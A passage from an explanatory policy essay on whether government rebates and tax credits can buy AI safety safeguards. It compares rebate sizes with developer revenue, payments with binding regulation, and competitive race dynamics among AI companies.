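The $50 million rebate is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $50 million every six and a half hours. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, not counting another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power. The rebate is less than 0.006% of the $895.4 billion.

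The rebate could still be useful. A developer deciding whether to pursue SL3 should compare the $50 million rebate with the $125 million cost of the work, and it covers 40% of that cost however large the company is. But if the work also delays the next model, the delay may cost far more than the work. At the $13 billion a month implied by Gan's model, the rebate would cover less than three hours of delay.

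Paying for a large increase in safety research would be much more expensive. Moving from 5% to 25% in Gan's table means shifting a fifth of a developer's computing power to safety research. A fifth of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is $179 billion, though not all of these commitments are for computing power. A government could afford specific safeguards, but probably not a change on that scale.

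### Payments or binding rules

Arbel argues that rewards could redirect some spending at the margin and also change the culture of American AI development. Arbel hopes for a "Volvo moment", in which developers compete on safety as Volvo did with seat belts. The comparison works best for safeguards that customers value and that don't slow developers down. Governments eventually made seat belts compulsory, so Volvo's example is partly an argument for binding rules.

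Some people in the industry want such rules. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2026 for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on aviation, with compulsory technical testing. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Established companies might benefit from rules that keep out new competitors, but these requests also fit the models above, in which a developer may want a limit only if it binds its rivals too.

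Competition can override a company's own safety standards. ARI (2025), the group that proposed the 25% tax credit, notes that OpenAI reportedly rushed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its market lead. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's limits for harmful persuasion. OpenAI would have had to weigh any reward for finishing the evaluations properly against the value of launching sooner.

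The laboratory experiment also suggests that people in a race watch their rivals closely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also earned more immediately but increased the chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it.

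The 338 people in the main analysis weren't running companies, and the findings about rivals were exploratory. The experiment also varied the risk of a setback rather than a reward for safety. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a modest change in one developer's incentives would outweigh the fear of falling behind.

Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little because they want to outcompete one another, and a country that limits how fast its own developers move may help foreign ones. Payments don't create this disadvantage. Competition also doesn't always make companies move too quickly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may hold back while they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

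The case for payments is strongest for safeguards that cost money but take little time, such as many protections for model weights. If the government offers every developer the same terms, accepting them need not put any developer at a cost disadvantage. But where safety requires a developer to give up a lead, the payment would have to match the value of that lead, and a limit that binds every developer would cost the public far less. A government that can't yet agree on such a limit can still pay for safeguards that take little time, as long as it doesn't use the payments as a reason to delay the limit.
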